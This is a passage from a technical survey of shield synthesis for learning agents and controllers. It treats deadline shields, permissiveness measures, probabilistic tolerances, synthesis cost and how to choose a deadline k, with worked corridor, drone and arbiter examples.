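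A numerical measure makes all shields comparable. Bouyer and colleagues give each move a penalty for blocking it and average a strategy's penalties per step over an infinite run. A lower average means a more permissive strategy. Under this measure, a most permissive winning strategy always exists, even for parity games. Deciding whether some winning strategy has a penalty below a given threshold is in both NP and coNP, which suggests the problem is not among the hardest in NP.

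For a recurring goal, this measure captures the effect of the deadline. Suppose the agent that may wait or go returns to its first state after each visit to the goal, and blocking a wait carries a penalty of 1. A recurring deadline of k steps blocks at most one wait every k steps, so its penalty is 1/k. A strategy that allows a longer wait before each visit than before the previous one has penalty 0 and still ensures infinitely many visits. It is therefore most permissive under the measure, but it has no fixed deadline and needs unbounded memory.

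A long-run average penalty is useless for a goal that the agent must reach only once, because the moves blocked before arrival contribute nothing to it. *Permissive Equilibria in Multiplayer Reachability Games* (Goeminne and Monmege, 2024) instead uses the highest total penalty along any allowed run. *Multi-weighted Reachability Games and Their Application to Permissiveness* (Brihaye and Goeminne, 2023) weighs such a total against the worst-case cost of reaching the goal. If every step costs 1, that worst-case cost is the latest possible arrival time, so a bound on it is a deadline.

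Suppose a robot can take a route of three steps or one of five, and blocking either route adds a penalty of 1. Blocking the longer route gives a worst-case time of 3 and a penalty of 1, while allowing both gives a worst-case time of 5 and no penalty. Neither option is better on both measures. Brihaye and Goeminne compute all the best trade-offs of this kind in exponential time, and they prove that deciding whether a strategy can keep both the time and the penalty within given bounds is PSPACE-complete.

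The total penalty reflects the agent's choice of routes but not its freedom to wait. In the original model, where the agent may wait or go, every deadline shield blocks exactly one wait on its worst run. The penalty is therefore 1 whether the deadline k is 1 or 1,000, so by this measure the shortest deadline is the best.

An experimenter can instead measure the fraction of a particular agent's proposed actions that the shield allows. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* reports this fraction, and its results show how much it depends on the agent. On a small grid with slippery cells, a classical shield allowed 2 per cent of the actions proposed by an agent that pursued only reward and 12 per cent of those proposed by an agent that acted at random. The fraction also depends on the agent in the corridor. If the person blocks whenever possible, a robot that always proposes to stay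 is allowed to do so in 4 of 12 steps with k = 12 and in 12 of 20 with k = 20. The shield never overrules a robot that always heads for the dock.

### Deadlines with a tolerance for lateness

An ideal shield for a probabilistic deadline would satisfy the same two conditions as a classical shield. It would ensure that every shielded agent arrives within k steps with probability at least 1−ε, and it would never change the behaviour of an agent that already meets this requirement.

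For ε = 0, such a shield exists whenever the deadline is realizable. Only finitely many sequences of events are possible within k steps, so arriving with probability 1 means arriving in all of them. This requirement is the same as the ordinary deadline on a model that contains exactly the outcomes with positive probability.

For probabilistic safety in general, *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* proves that the two conditions can conflict. For every risk threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model with five states and no cycles in which no shield satisfies both.

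The theorem is about the risk of reaching a bad state, but its proof also works for deadlines. Suppose a robot has two steps left and ε = 0.05. The first step takes it to the dock with probability 0.9, or to room A or room B with probability 0.05 each. In either room, it can go and reach the dock on time, or wait and be late.

- An agent that waits only in A is late with probability 0.05, which is acceptable.
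- An agent that waits only in B is also late with probability 0.05.
- An agent that waits in both rooms is late with probability 0.1, which is too high.

The shield must allow waiting in A to avoid interfering with the first agent, and waiting in B to avoid interfering with the second. It then also lets the third agent wait in both rooms, because each run visits only one room and the shield cannot observe what the agent would have done in the other.

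The same construction works for every tolerance ε strictly between 0 and 1 if each room has a probability equal to the smaller of ε and 1/2. In all these models, the robot could guarantee arriving on time by never waiting, so the conflict comes from the tolerance rather than from an unreachable goal.

Not every model has this conflict. In the example of the door that opens with probability 1/2 at each attempt, with k = 10 and ε = 1/512, the robot needs at least nine attempts, so it can wait at most once. If the agent does not randomize its choices, a shield that allows at most one wait satisfies both conditions. Only the run in which the door has stayed shut continues, so the shield observes every decision that matters.

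A lemma in the same paper links this conflict to the failure of the combined deadline shield. A shield that allows a set of policies also allows every policy whose histories each match some policy in the set. So a shield that allows every policy that waits for a while and then goes also allows waiting forever, because each finite history of waiting forever matches one of those policies. Similarly, a shield that allows the policies that wait in only one room also allows waiting in both, because each history of waiting in both rooms matches one of them.

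When no ideal shield exists, the designer has to decide which acceptable agents to restrict. The paper calls a safe shield saturated if allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. Saturated shields always exist, but there may be many. In the example, one allows waiting only in A and another only in B. Others allow waiting with probability up to p in A and up to 1−p in B. The earlier remedy gives each outcome its own tolerance, and dividing the tolerance between the rooms amounts to the same choice.

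The paper also defines two shields that avoid the choice by making an assumption about the unseen branches. The optimistic shield assumes the agent acts as safely as possible there. It never restricts an acceptable agent, but in the example it allows waiting in both rooms, which doubles the permitted risk. The pessimistic shield assumes the worst and blocks waiting in both rooms, as a strict deadline would. In the paper's experiments, pessimistic shields permitted the same actions as classical ones.

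A third approach builds the shield from records of the agent's behaviour. It starts with the safest actions and adds recorded choices one at a time, as long as the worst-case risk stays within the threshold. In a drone delivery task with a risk threshold of 0.2, this raised the share of allowed actions from 21 to 66 per cent for an agent that pursued reward alone. The result depends on the order of the records, because choices added early can leave too little room under the threshold for later ones. In the two-room example, if the first recorded wait is in room A, the shield permits waiting there and must then forbid it in room B.

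## How the deadline affects model size and synthesis time

A longer deadline gives the agent more freedom but can make the shield larger and slower to compute. The increase in size and synthesis time depends mainly on how many deadlines run at once and how the shield tracks the time left.

### One timer

The countdown takes every value from 0 to k, so pairing it with the model's states multiplies the number of states by k+1. (The automaton's satisfied state adds at most one more copy of the model.) The corridor has 9 states, so k = 12 gives 9 · 13 = 117 pairs. The drone's 30-minute deadline became 257 steps, so a model with 10,000 states would give 2.58 million pairs.

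If a tool stores every pair separately, the solving time grows by the same factor of k+1. A symbolic tool describes sets of states by formulas over bits, so the timer needs only about log₂(k+1) bits (4 for k = 12 and 9 for k = 257), and doubling the deadline adds one bit. The formulas can still become large, so a small number of bits does not guarantee a fast computation.

For a single goal, the rank rule avoids the product. In the corridor, the shield stores 9 ranks and a countdown instead of 117 pairs. The time to compute the ranks does not depend on k either. The algorithm works backwards from the goal and counts, for each action, how many possible outcomes still lack a rank. A state gets its rank as soon as one of its actions has no such outcomes left. Each transition lowers a count only once, so the total work is linear in the size of the model.

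This saving depends on assuming a worst-case environment. With a probabilistic deadline, the shield needs the maximum probability of arriving in time for each combination of state and number of steps left. In the corridor, that is again 117 values, and computing them takes k passes over the model.

### Several timers

Each independent timer multiplies the model size by k+1. If m kinds of request each have a deadline of k steps, the combined factor is (k+1)^m, which is 2,197 for m = 3 and k = 12. In a symbolic tool, these three timers take 12 bits, compared with 4 bits for a single timer.

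If three goals share the same start and deadline, they need only one countdown and a record of which goals the agent has already reached. The factor is then (k+1)·2^m, or 104.

A designer can also make the agent serve the goals in a fixed order. The shield then tracks only the current goal and the time left for it, which gives about m(k+1) combinations, or 39. But visits made out of order don't count, so a robot that passes the third stop on its way to the first has to come back to it later. If each goal gets k steps of its own, a full round may take mk steps, so a request may have to wait m times as long.

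Rank tables stop working when pursuing one goal uses time the agent needs for another. Suppose the corridor has no person in it, the dock is in cell 0, a shelf is in cell 4 and the robot is in cell 2. The robot must reach the dock within n₁ steps and the shelf within n₂ steps. Each is two steps away, so the rank for either goal alone is 2. To reach both in time, the robot needs n₁ ≥ 2 and n₂ ≥ 6 if it visits the dock first, or n₁ ≥ 6 and n₂ ≥ 2 if it visits the shelf first.

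Two separate deadline shields would not detect this conflict. With 3 steps left for each goal, both shields allow the robot to stay in place. One step later, one shield allows only a move toward the dock and the other allows only a move toward the shelf, so no action satisfies both.

A joint shield can store only the smallest winning combinations, because a winning combination still wins if any timer has more time left. In cell 2, the smallest are (2, 6) and (6, 2). With two timers, a state has at most k+1 smallest pairs, since for each n₁ only the pair with the lowest n₂ matters. With m timers, the limit is (k+1)^(m−1), which is smaller than the number of possible combinations by only one factor of k+1.

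The designer can also use the separate ranks to shrink the joint game before solving it. If a goal has fewer steps left than its own rank, that combination of state and timer values is losing regardless of the other timers, so the designer can leave it out. For the same reason, it helps to solve the ordinary safety game first and add timers only to states in W.

*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) measures how much this kind of pruning saves in a related problem. Its shields limit a car's speed, acceleration and higher derivatives of its position, so each game state has to include several past positions. Storing d positions on a map with |S| cells can take |S|^d states, which grows much faster than a timer does. The paper's staged method solves the game for the simplest limit, discards the histories that already lose, and then adds the next limit.

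On a grid of about 470 by 120 cells, each later stage could discard almost 90 per cent of its histories at the start. The staged method took 19.1 seconds on a laptop, while solving the full game at once took 48.1 seconds. On a slightly larger grid, the staged method took 24.3 seconds and the other method exceeded the one-minute limit. The gain depends on how much the early stages remove. In a benchmark where they removed nothing, the staged method was slightly slower, taking 3.9 seconds compared with 3.7.

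### Measurements from 2015 and 2017

Early hardware shields show how synthesis time can grow with the bound on an "eventually" requirement. In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues took the first ten formulas from a published catalogue of common specification patterns and added a bound wherever a formula contained a liveness requirement. They ran a Python prototype on a laptop with a 2.6 GHz processor and 8 GB of memory, so the absolute times are out of date, but their growth is still informative.

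Three of the patterns matter here. In the formulas, x U y means that y holds at some point and x holds at every step before then.

- "p eventually" is F p.
- "p after q" is G ¬q ∨ F(q ∧ F p). Either q never holds, or q holds at some point and p holds then or later.
- "p before r" is G(q ∧ ¬r → (¬r U (p ∧ ¬r))), the tenth pattern. Once q has held without r, p must come before r does.

These shields are designed for systems that rarely make errors. If the system makes another error while the shield is still recovering from an earlier one, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the specification but no longer limits how far its outputs differ from the system's. In 2017, Könighofer and colleagues compared these shields with ones that have no fail-safe mode and continue recovering however often the system makes errors. The gates in the table are the logic gates in the finished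 shield.

| Requirement | Bound | Automaton states | Time with fail-safe mode | Time without | Gates with fail-safe mode | Gates without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p eventually | 256 | 259 | 33 s | 39 s | 134 | 106 |
| p after q | 64 | 67 | 0.37 s | 0.58 s | 349 | 114 |
| p after q | 256 | 259 | 34 s | 38 s | 890 | 150 |
| p before r | 12 | 14 | 5.4 s | 168 s | 2,901 | 49,840 |
| p before r | 14 | 16 | 38 s | not given | 6,020 | not given |
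| p before r | 16 | 18 | 377 s | not given | 13,140 | not given |

For "p after q", quadrupling the bound made synthesis take about 90 times as long, so the time grew much faster than the automaton. For "p before r", the time grew far more steeply. Raising the bound from 12 to 14 multiplied the time by 7, and raising it from 14 to 16 multiplied the time by 10. At that pace, synthesis with a bound of 20 would take about ten hours, although the automaton would have only 22 states.

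### Why one pattern is so much slower

The difference comes from what these shields do after an error. A hardware controller has an internal state that the shield cannot observe. In one test, the shield stopped a bus arbiter, a circuit that controls access to a shared data connection, from starting a transfer too early. The arbiter continued as if the transfer had started, so its state did not match the shield's until the blocked transfer would have ended.

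To recover, the shield must work out which state the controller is in. It assumes that the controller intended a correct output and tracks every automaton state that such an output could have led to, ruling some out as later outputs arrive. The shield's monitor therefore works with sets of automaton states (a subset construction), and an automaton with |Q| states has 2^|Q| such sets.

In "p before r", the sets can become large. Suppose n steps are left for p and the controller wrongly outputs r. If the correct output was p, the requirement is settled for now. If the correct output was neither signal, n−1 steps are left. The shield has to track both cases. When q then holds again without p, the settled case starts a new timer at the full bound, while the unsettled case continues from its lower value. Another wrong r can add a further case, so the shield may have to track many timer values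 at once. The fail-safe mode limits this growth because a second error during recovery leads to one fixed state instead of a larger set.

This growth does not occur for "p eventually". An output can be wrong only at the last step before the bound runs out, and every correct output at that step contains p, so the shield has only one state to track after an error. An automaton with 259 states has more than 10^77 sets of states, but the tool needed very few of them.

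The amount of memory in the finished shields fits this explanation. Numbering 259 states takes 9 bits, and the game contains the automaton twice, once for the controller's outputs and once for the shield's. Without sets, one would therefore expect 18 one-bit memory cells, which is how many the shields for a bound of 256 have. For "p before r" with a bound of 16, the automaton has 18 states and needs 5 bits, so one would expect 10 cells, but the shield with a fail-safe mode has 18.

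Synthesis can also be slow because no recovery bound exists. In 2015, the tool failed to finish within an hour on three sets of requirements for the bus arbiter, one of which had an automaton with only 12 states. The 2017 results show that none of the three has a recovery bound. The 2015 tool raised the bound by 1 after every failure, so it kept searching for a shield that does not exist.

### Shields that list allowed actions

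A shield that gives a learning agent a list of allowed actions needs no subset construction. The agent picks from the list, so the shield always receives a correct action and has nothing to guess. A post-posed shield for a learning agent can also avoid guessing, because after a correction the agent observes the actual resulting state and continues from there. The times in the table therefore do not apply directly to deadline shields for reinforcement learning.

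Könighofer and colleagues also built listing shields in 2017, for a human operator who directs a drone between waypoints. The map alone gave an automaton with 16 states. Adding a requirement to visit a certain location within 7 steps of a sensor alarm raised this to 84 states, and synthesis took 0.9 seconds. Adding instead a requirement to return to the landing site within 10 steps of a low-battery signal gave 115 states, and synthesis took 1.6 seconds. Both automata are smaller than the maximum from the general count, which is 16 · 8 = 128 states for the alarm and 16 · 11 = 176 for the battery.

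These times also include computing a shield for every subset of the requirements, which lets the tool show the operator which requirements rule out an action. Adding a rule about areas with poor radio contact raised the time from 0.9 to 3.95 seconds, although the automaton for the alarm stayed at 84 states.

The drone's mission has a second sensor with its own 7-step deadline, but none of the experiments combines both alarms with the battery. By the general count, a model with a timer for each of the three could have up to 16 · 8 · 8 · 11 = 11,264 states.

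Newer tools handle larger models. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) computes shields for systems with continuous states by dividing the state space into a grid of cells. In one example, a player must travel a certain distance before a deadline and chooses between a fast action with a high penalty and a slow action with a low one. Synthesis took 82 seconds on a grid of 40,000 cells. A second program then merged neighbouring cells that allow the same actions into 60 regions.

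Synthesis time depends on more than the number of cells. The same tool took 218 seconds for a bouncing ball with 1.43 million cells, but 1,430 seconds for an electrical converter with 136,800 cells. The tool finds the possible outcomes of an action by simulating it from sample points in each cell. The converter is noisy, so the tool ran each simulation 20 times, while one run per sample point was enough for the ball.

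Sampling can miss a rare outcome. In a deadline shield, missing the slowest outcome would make a rank too low, and the shield would let the agent waste time it needs to meet the deadline. Brorholt and colleagues therefore tested each finished shield in 10,000 simulated runs and found no violations, which is statistical evidence that the shields are correct but not proof.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present a Python library that connects shield synthesis to standard learning software. In their sample code, the shield allows an action if the risk of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps is at most 5 per cent. The 15 steps are a look-ahead window rather than a deadline, so the shield needs only one risk value for each state and action. To enforce a deadline, a user would have to add the countdown to the model. Because the library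 represents every state individually, each extra step of the deadline would add another copy of the model. Pranger and Könighofer say this representation restricts the library to small state spaces, and they plan to add symbolic methods.

### The length of a step

Halving the length of a step doubles k. A deadline of 30 minutes is 257 steps of 7 seconds, 514 steps of 3.5 seconds or 18,000 steps of a tenth of a second. Shortening the step from 7 seconds to a tenth of a second makes an explicit product about 70 times larger, while a binary timer grows from 9 bits to 15.

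A rank table keeps the same number of entries, but shorter steps often require a finer model too. The robot in the earlier hallway example leaves each 1-metre cell within 3 steps. With steps half as long, it may need 5, so the model has to count more steps in each cell. If the designer halves the width of the cells instead, a two-dimensional map has four times as many cells, and with the doubled deadline the explicit product becomes eight times as large.

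Longer steps make the model smaller, but the agent then reacts less often. The environment can also do more within each step, which may raise the ranks measured in seconds.

A better choice of coordinates can reduce model size and synthesis time more than a longer step does. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) studies a bouncing ball that a player must keep in motion, with a decision every tenth of a second. A grid over height and velocity had 520,000 cells, and the computation took 19 minutes. Replacing height with the ball's mechanical energy, which stays constant in free fall, reduced the grid to 650 cells and the time to 1.3 seconds, with the same step length. Both computations relied on sampling. On the original grid, a method guaranteed to find every possible outcome took 41 hours.

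Counting steps becomes inaccurate when the time between decisions varies. In one version of the ball example in *Uppaal Coshy*, the player acts at random intervals of 0.05 to 0.1 seconds. To guarantee a deadline of 30 seconds, the step countdown would have to be based on the longest interval, which gives k = 300. If every interval were 0.05 seconds, the countdown would reach zero after 15 seconds, so the shield would force the agent to arrive in half the time available.

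### Clocks instead of counters

A timed automaton measures time with real-valued clocks. The clocks all advance at the same rate, and a transition can reset any of them to zero. The automaton can therefore express a 30-minute deadline as a single condition, such as x ≤ 1800 for a clock x in seconds, instead of a chain of counting states.

Bloem, Jensen and colleagues (2020) synthesize shields from such specifications in *It's Time to Play Safe*. Their running example is a light switch that, among other things, must blink at least once every 3 time units while it is off, which is a recurring deadline. They solve the resulting game with a tool that works on zones, which are sets of clock values described by inequalities. One zone can cover a stretch of time that a counter would divide into thousands of states. But the number of zones can still grow quickly as a designer adds clocks, so handling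 several independent deadlines remains computationally demanding.

A timed shield that lists allowed actions must also indicate whether the agent may wait. The list can change while the agent waits, as some actions become available and others expire. When any further delay would leave the winning region, the shield removes waiting from the list and the agent must act immediately. The game for such a shield consists only of the specification's monitor and a component that can produce any output at any time.

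Correcting a system's outputs after it produces them is harder in continuous time. At the last possible moment, the shield cannot detect whether the system is about to act. Bloem and colleagues therefore let the shield take over at that point, so it may override a system that would have acted just in time.

The model again grows sharply if the shield must also hand control back after an error. The system may have moved to the wrong state, reset a clock by mistake or missed a reset. The shield runs a separate copy of the specification for each possible fault and hands back control only when all the copies that still fit the observations agree. Covering every fault of a given type takes exponentially many copies, for much the same reason that the hardware shields need sets of states.

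Bloem and colleagues tested timed shields on simulated platoons of 2 to 10 cars that had to keep a safe distance. They measured crashes and rewards but not synthesis time, so the experiment does not show how much synthesis time a clock saves compared with a counter when the deadline is long.

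## Choosing the deadline

A workable deadline k is no shorter than the smallest number of steps in which a shield can guarantee arrival in the model's worst case, and no longer than the application allows. The designer can divide any steps between these limits between the agent's freedom and margins for error.

### The lower limit

For a goal that the agent must reach once from a known start, the smallest realizable k is the rank of the initial state. Many obligations begin later. For example, if an operator may call the corridor robot back to its dock at any moment, the obligation begins wherever the robot is at that moment, so the smallest realizable k is the largest rank among the states it could be in. This is 8, the rank of cell 4 with the flag clear.

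A designer who checks only the initial state can choose a deadline that is far too short. If the robot starts each day in cell 1, which has rank 2, a response requirement with k = 2 is realizable. Synthesis succeeds without a warning, but the shield never lets the robot past cell 1. A better method is to list the states in which the agent needs to be free to work and use the largest rank among them as k. If any of these states has infinite rank, no k is large enough.

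For a recurring goal, the deadline must also cover the outward trip, which is why the robot needed k = 12 to visit cell 4. Any steps it spends working there add to that 12.

### The upper limit

The survey by Koenighofer and colleagues lists three sources for a finite horizon: the mission time, the expected battery life and the time a safety procedure requires. Their horizon is the period over which a probabilistic shield limits the risk of an accident, but the same quantities limit how long a goal may take. Another source is the longest wait a user will tolerate. If several limits apply, the deadline is the shortest of them. The expected battery life is too long for a strict deadline because a particular battery may run out sooner, so the designer should use the shortest life the battery could have.

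Suppose the operator in the corridor will wait at most 15 steps after a call. The lower limit is 8, which leaves 7 steps to distribute.

If the operator would wait only 6 steps, the limits would cross, and something would have to change:

- **The model.** If the person can block only once during the whole trip, the robot needs at most 5 steps from cell 4. The designer may assume this only if it is true.
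- **The goal.** With a second dock in cell 4, and a person who still blocks only moves toward the first dock, the largest rank falls from 8 to 2.
- **The requirement.** The operator can accept a longer wait, or accept that the robot never enters cell 4, since the largest rank in the other cells is 6.

Koenighofer and colleagues mention only the last kind of change. When no safe action exists, they recommend lowering the requirements if possible.

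### Searching upward or solving the unbounded game

The obvious way to find the lower limit is to try k = 0, 1, 2 and so on until synthesis succeeds. The 2015 tool by Könighofer and colleagues searches for its shields' recovery bound this way. A failed attempt could mean either that the bound is too small or that no bound works.

Their example of the second case has two outputs, o₁ and o₂. The controller must either always produce o₁ without o₂, or never produce o₁. If it starts by producing both, the shield has to correct the output, which commits the shield to one of the two modes. The controller may then continue in the other mode, so the shield has to keep changing its outputs forever, even though they are consistent with a single initial mistake.

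Könighofer and colleagues therefore also describe a game without a bound. In place of the counter, it has a marker that records whether a recovery is still going on, and the shield must bring recoveries to an end infinitely often. This is a recurring goal. If the shield cannot achieve it, no recovery bound exists. If it can, it has a memoryless strategy, and under such a strategy the recoveries have a maximum length. (Recoveries of 2, 4, 8 and more steps would also satisfy the recurring goal, but a strategy that produces them needs infinite memory.)

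Solving this game also gives a value for the bound. The standard algorithm has two nested loops. The outer loop discards states from which the shield cannot keep returning to the goal. The inner loop works backwards from the goal states, one step per round. The number of inner rounds in the last pass of the outer loop is the maximum length of a recovery. Könighofer and colleagues suggest then using the first method to lower this value until synthesis fails.

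The method also works for deadlines because the algorithm does not depend on what the goal states mean. If the goal states are those in which the robot is docked, the inner loop computes the sets R₀, R₁, R₂, … that define the ranks. If the agent must reach the goal only once, the outer loop is unnecessary, and each state's rank is the smallest possible deadline from that state.

For a recurring goal, the number of rounds k derived from the largest rank may be higher than necessary, because it also covers states that the agent could avoid. For the corridor robot that cannot wait at its dock, the largest rank is 8, which gives k = 9, but k = 3 is also realizable. If one k is realizable, every larger k is too, so the designer can find the smallest realizable k with a binary search between 0 and 9.

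In the corridor, the upward search for a single visit would solve nine safety games, one for each k from 0 to 8, with a total of 405 pairs of model state and countdown. The rank computation needs only one pass over 9 states.

Searching over k is still useful when several timers interact and there is no rank table. The search should start at the longest deadline the application allows, which is 15 steps. If synthesis fails there, it also fails at every smaller k, so a single test shows whether any acceptable deadline is achievable. To find out whether a longer deadline would help, the designer can solve the unbounded game.

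### When the specification is a temporal logic formula

A rank table does not cover every formula that combines several eventualities with other requirements. Prompt-LTL, the logic of Kupferman and colleagues, handles these with the operator "prompt eventually", written F_P. With bound k, F_P p holds at step i if p holds at some step from i to i+k. The requirement that the robot answer every call becomes G (call → F_P docked).

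All waiting times share this one bound. If each run could have its own bound, F_P would mean the same as the ordinary "eventually", because any run that reaches p does so after some finite number of steps.

Deciding whether some bound makes a formula realizable is 2EXPTIME-complete. This means that an algorithm can decide it in time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem solvable within such a time. The hardness comes from ordinary linear temporal logic, whose realizability problem is already 2EXPTIME-complete and is a special case. For the other half, Kupferman and colleagues remove the bound from the formula:

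1. They give the agent an extra output, a colour, which is green or red at each step and must change infinitely often.
2. They replace each F_P p by the ordinary requirement that p hold no later than the second colour change from now.
3. They test whether the new formula, which no longer mentions k, is realizable.

If the agent can satisfy the original formula with bound k, it can change colour every k steps and satisfy the new formula. For the converse, suppose a strategy with n memory states satisfies the new formula. No colour can last longer than n+1 steps, because the strategy would then return to an earlier memory state while the colour stayed the same, and the environment could repeat its inputs from that point so that the colour never changed again. Every p therefore arrives within two colour periods, or 2n+2 steps, which is 22 steps for a strategy with 10 memory states.

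Finding the smallest bound appears to be harder. *Optimal Bounds in Parametric LTL Games* (Zimmermann, 2011) announced a doubly-exponential-time algorithm, but the corrected journal version reports a mistake in one of the proofs. The repaired algorithm takes triply-exponential time, and the corrected version leaves the exact complexity open. *Parameterized Linear Temporal Logics Meet Costs* (2015) obtains the same triply-exponential limit for more expressive logics.

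The extra exponential comes from counting, because the automaton that checks a formula against a doubly-exponential bound may need triply-exponentially many states. Tentrup and colleagues note that doubly-exponential time suffices if the smallest bound is at most exponential in the formula's length. A designer who will reject any deadline above 15 steps does not need the slower computation.

Tentrup and colleagues also approximate the smallest bound in doubly-exponential time. They limit each colour period to b steps, find the smallest b for which the new formula is realizable, and return 2b. The smallest bound then lies between b and 2b. With an application limit of 15 steps, there are three possible results:

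| Smallest b | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 7 or less | The deadline 2b is realizable and within the limit |
| 8 to 15 | Undecided, so the designer must test k = 15 exactly |
| 16 or more | No deadline within the limit is realizable |

They argue that an approximation is often enough because the exact optimum depends on how finely the model divides the problem. Zimmermann makes a similar point about choosing k by hand.

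The smallest bound is also not always the best choice, because a shorter wait can require more memory. Tentrup and colleagues synthesized a controller that can grant one of six resources at a time and must grant two of them promptly. A strategy with 6 memory states achieved a bound of 6, while a bound of 4 took 8 states and a bound of 2 took 12. For example, a controller can grant the two urgent resources and then one of the other four, taking those four in turn. No urgent request waits more than 2 steps, but the controller needs more memory to keep track of the full 12-step cycle.

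Failed attempts were slow in these experiments. The tool took 1,009 seconds to show that no 8-state strategy achieves a bound of 2, but only 72 seconds to find a 12-state strategy that does. This is another reason not to search upward from a very small deadline.

Different requests can also have different bounds. Zimmermann minimizes the longest bound by giving every request the same bound and making it as short as possible. To minimize the bound for just one request, he uses colours for the others, which keeps their bounds finite without fixing their values. A designer could use the second method to find how quickly an emergency call can be answered if routine calls only need to be answered by some deadline.

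### Deadlines that depend on the starting state

The largest rank sets the lower limit for a uniform deadline, but such a deadline can be lax for requests that begin close to the goal. With k = 15, a robot called from cell 1 may waste 13 steps, because its rank there is 2.

The designer can instead give each starting state s its own deadline, such as rank(s) + 4. A call then allows 6 steps from cell 1 and 12 from cell 4 if the flag is clear. Such a deadline is always realizable where the rank is finite, so the shield does not have to keep the robot out of distant cells between calls. This changes only the starting value of the countdown, not the rank table.

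The timer needs a new rule because the oldest call may no longer be the most urgent. Suppose the operator calls at step 10, when the robot is in cell 4, so the deadline is step 22. The person blocks nothing, the robot reaches cell 1 at step 13, and the operator calls again, with a deadline of step 19. One countdown is still enough if each new call resets it to the smaller of the time left and the new call's allowance. In this example, the countdown drops from 9 to 6. The time left and the new allowance are both at least as large as the current rank, so the shield can still guarantee arrival.

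A deadline proportional to the rank gives more slack where the rank is higher. If the deadline is one and a half times the rank, a call from cell 4 gives 4 steps of slack and a call from cell 1 gives only 1. An agent that earns reward by delaying could learn to wait for calls in cell 4. Setting the deadline to the rank plus a fixed number of steps removes this incentive.

### Margins for delay and model error

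The operator's 15 steps start at the call, but the shield starts counting only when it receives the call. If the signal takes one step to arrive, the shield has 14 steps left. The robot may move during that step, but the lower limit of 8 already accounts for every cell it could move to.

A delay in observing the robot's position, by contrast, means the shield has to allow for every cell the robot could be in. Suppose the shield's information is one step old, and the robot has just tried to move toward the dock from cell 3 with the flag clear. The robot is now in cell 2, or still in cell 3 if the move was blocked. The shield can let the robot stay only if at least 7 steps remain, whereas 5 would be enough if the shield had observed the robot in cell 2.

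This delay does not raise the lower limit in the corridor, because a move toward the dock lowers the rank in every state. In other models, the right action may depend on the missing information. A robot that doesn't know whether it has already passed its turn may go the wrong way whatever it chooses. Subtracting a few steps from the deadline does not solve that problem, so the designer has to compute ranks for sets of possible states.

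The designer can hold back part of the time as a reserve for errors in the model. The model assumes that the person never blocks the robot twice in a row. Each time the person does, the second block reduces the slack by one step, so a reserve of 2 steps covers two such blocks. If one of them leaves the robot with less time than its rank, the shield adds a step from the reserve to its countdown and continues.

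With one step for the signal and two in reserve, the operator's limit of 15 gives k = 12 for the shield:

| Use of the time after a call from cell 4 | Steps |
|---|---|
| Worst-case trip to the dock | 8 |
| Signal delay | 1 |
| Reserve for extra blocks | 2 |
| Slack for the agent | 4 |

Whether 4 steps of slack are enough depends on what the robot may need to finish before it leaves. If that takes 6 steps, the designer can give up the reserve, but then a single extra block may make the robot late.

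A reserve suits occasional errors, but changing the model is better if the person might regularly block twice in a row. The rank of cell 4 then becomes 12, which still leaves 3 of the 15 steps. If the person might block three times in a row, the rank becomes 16, which exceeds the 15 steps, so no deadline satisfies both limits.

Some errors grow with the length of the trip. If a wet floor makes every step take up to 20 per cent longer than planned, the time planned for 15 steps may be enough for only 12. A fixed reserve that covers the delay on a short trip would be too small on a long one.

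### Choosing k from a tolerated chance of lateness

If an occasional late arrival is acceptable, the deadline can be shorter than the largest rank. Let ε be the tolerated probability of arriving late. The designer computes qₙ(s), the highest achievable probability of arriving from state s within n steps, and increases n until qₙ(s) is at least 1−ε in every state where the obligation can begin. The first such n is the shortest possible deadline for that tolerance.

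Suppose that whenever the model allows the person in the corridor to block a move, they do so with probability 0.1, independently each time. A robot that starts in cell 4 with the flag clear and always heads for the dock needs 4 steps plus one for each block, and it can be blocked at most once in each cell.

| Deadline k | Chance of arriving late |
|---|---|
| 4 | 34 per cent |
| 5 | 5.2 per cent |
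| 6 | 0.37 per cent |
| 7 | 0.01 per cent |
| 8 | 0 |

If the operator will wait only 6 steps but accepts a 1 per cent chance of lateness, k = 6 is possible, although the strict version was unrealizable from cell 4. But the robot has little freedom, because these figures assume that it never wastes a step.

The result is sensitive to the estimated blocking probability. If the person actually blocks with probability 0.2, the chance of missing the 6-step deadline is 2.7 per cent, about seven times as high as under the estimate. A cautious designer would therefore use the highest blocking probability that the data support. At 0.2, a tolerance of 1 per cent requires k = 7, which gives a 0.16 per cent chance of missing the deadline.

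For repeated tasks, the tolerance has to cover all of them together. At the door that opens at random, k = 10 left about a 62 per cent chance of at least one late arrival in 1,000 trips. Limiting the risk to 0.001 per cent per trip brings that chance below 1 per cent. Each additional step halves the risk on a trip, so meeting this limit requires k = 17.

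## When a deadline gives enough progress, compared with shields that keep "eventually"

A designer who has found a workable k can still decide against a deadline. Several other shields work with "eventually" directly and don't need a k. Most of them protect an agent's progress without forcing it. Strategy-template shields force progress, but they give the designer less control over when it happens.

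### Preserving progress the agent already makes

A shield that corrects errors can stop a system from making progress. Könighofer and colleagues show this with an arbiter that receives requests and can grant resource 1, resource 2 or both. Without a shield, the arbiter grants each resource infinitely often. A safety rule requires it to answer certain requests by granting exactly one resource, and the arbiter breaks this rule at every second step by granting both. The shield has to remove one of the two grants, and it always removes the one for resource 1. Every correction is valid, and the shield never changes a correct output, but the clients waiting for resource 1 never get it.

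A liveness-preserving shield rules this out, because any liveness property that the system satisfies on its own must still hold after the shield's corrections. To build such a shield for recurring goals, Könighofer and colleagues solve a game with two Streett pairs. A Streett pair consists of two sets of states and requires any run that visits one set infinitely often to visit the other infinitely often too.

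One pair makes the shield end its recoveries infinitely often, so that it keeps handing control back. The other pair requires the corrected outputs to satisfy all the liveness properties if the arbiter's own outputs do. To check this, the game runs two copies of the automata for these properties, one reading the arbiter's outputs and the other reading the corrected outputs. A winning strategy may need memory, but for this arbiter the shield only has to store which grant it removed last time and remove the other one next.

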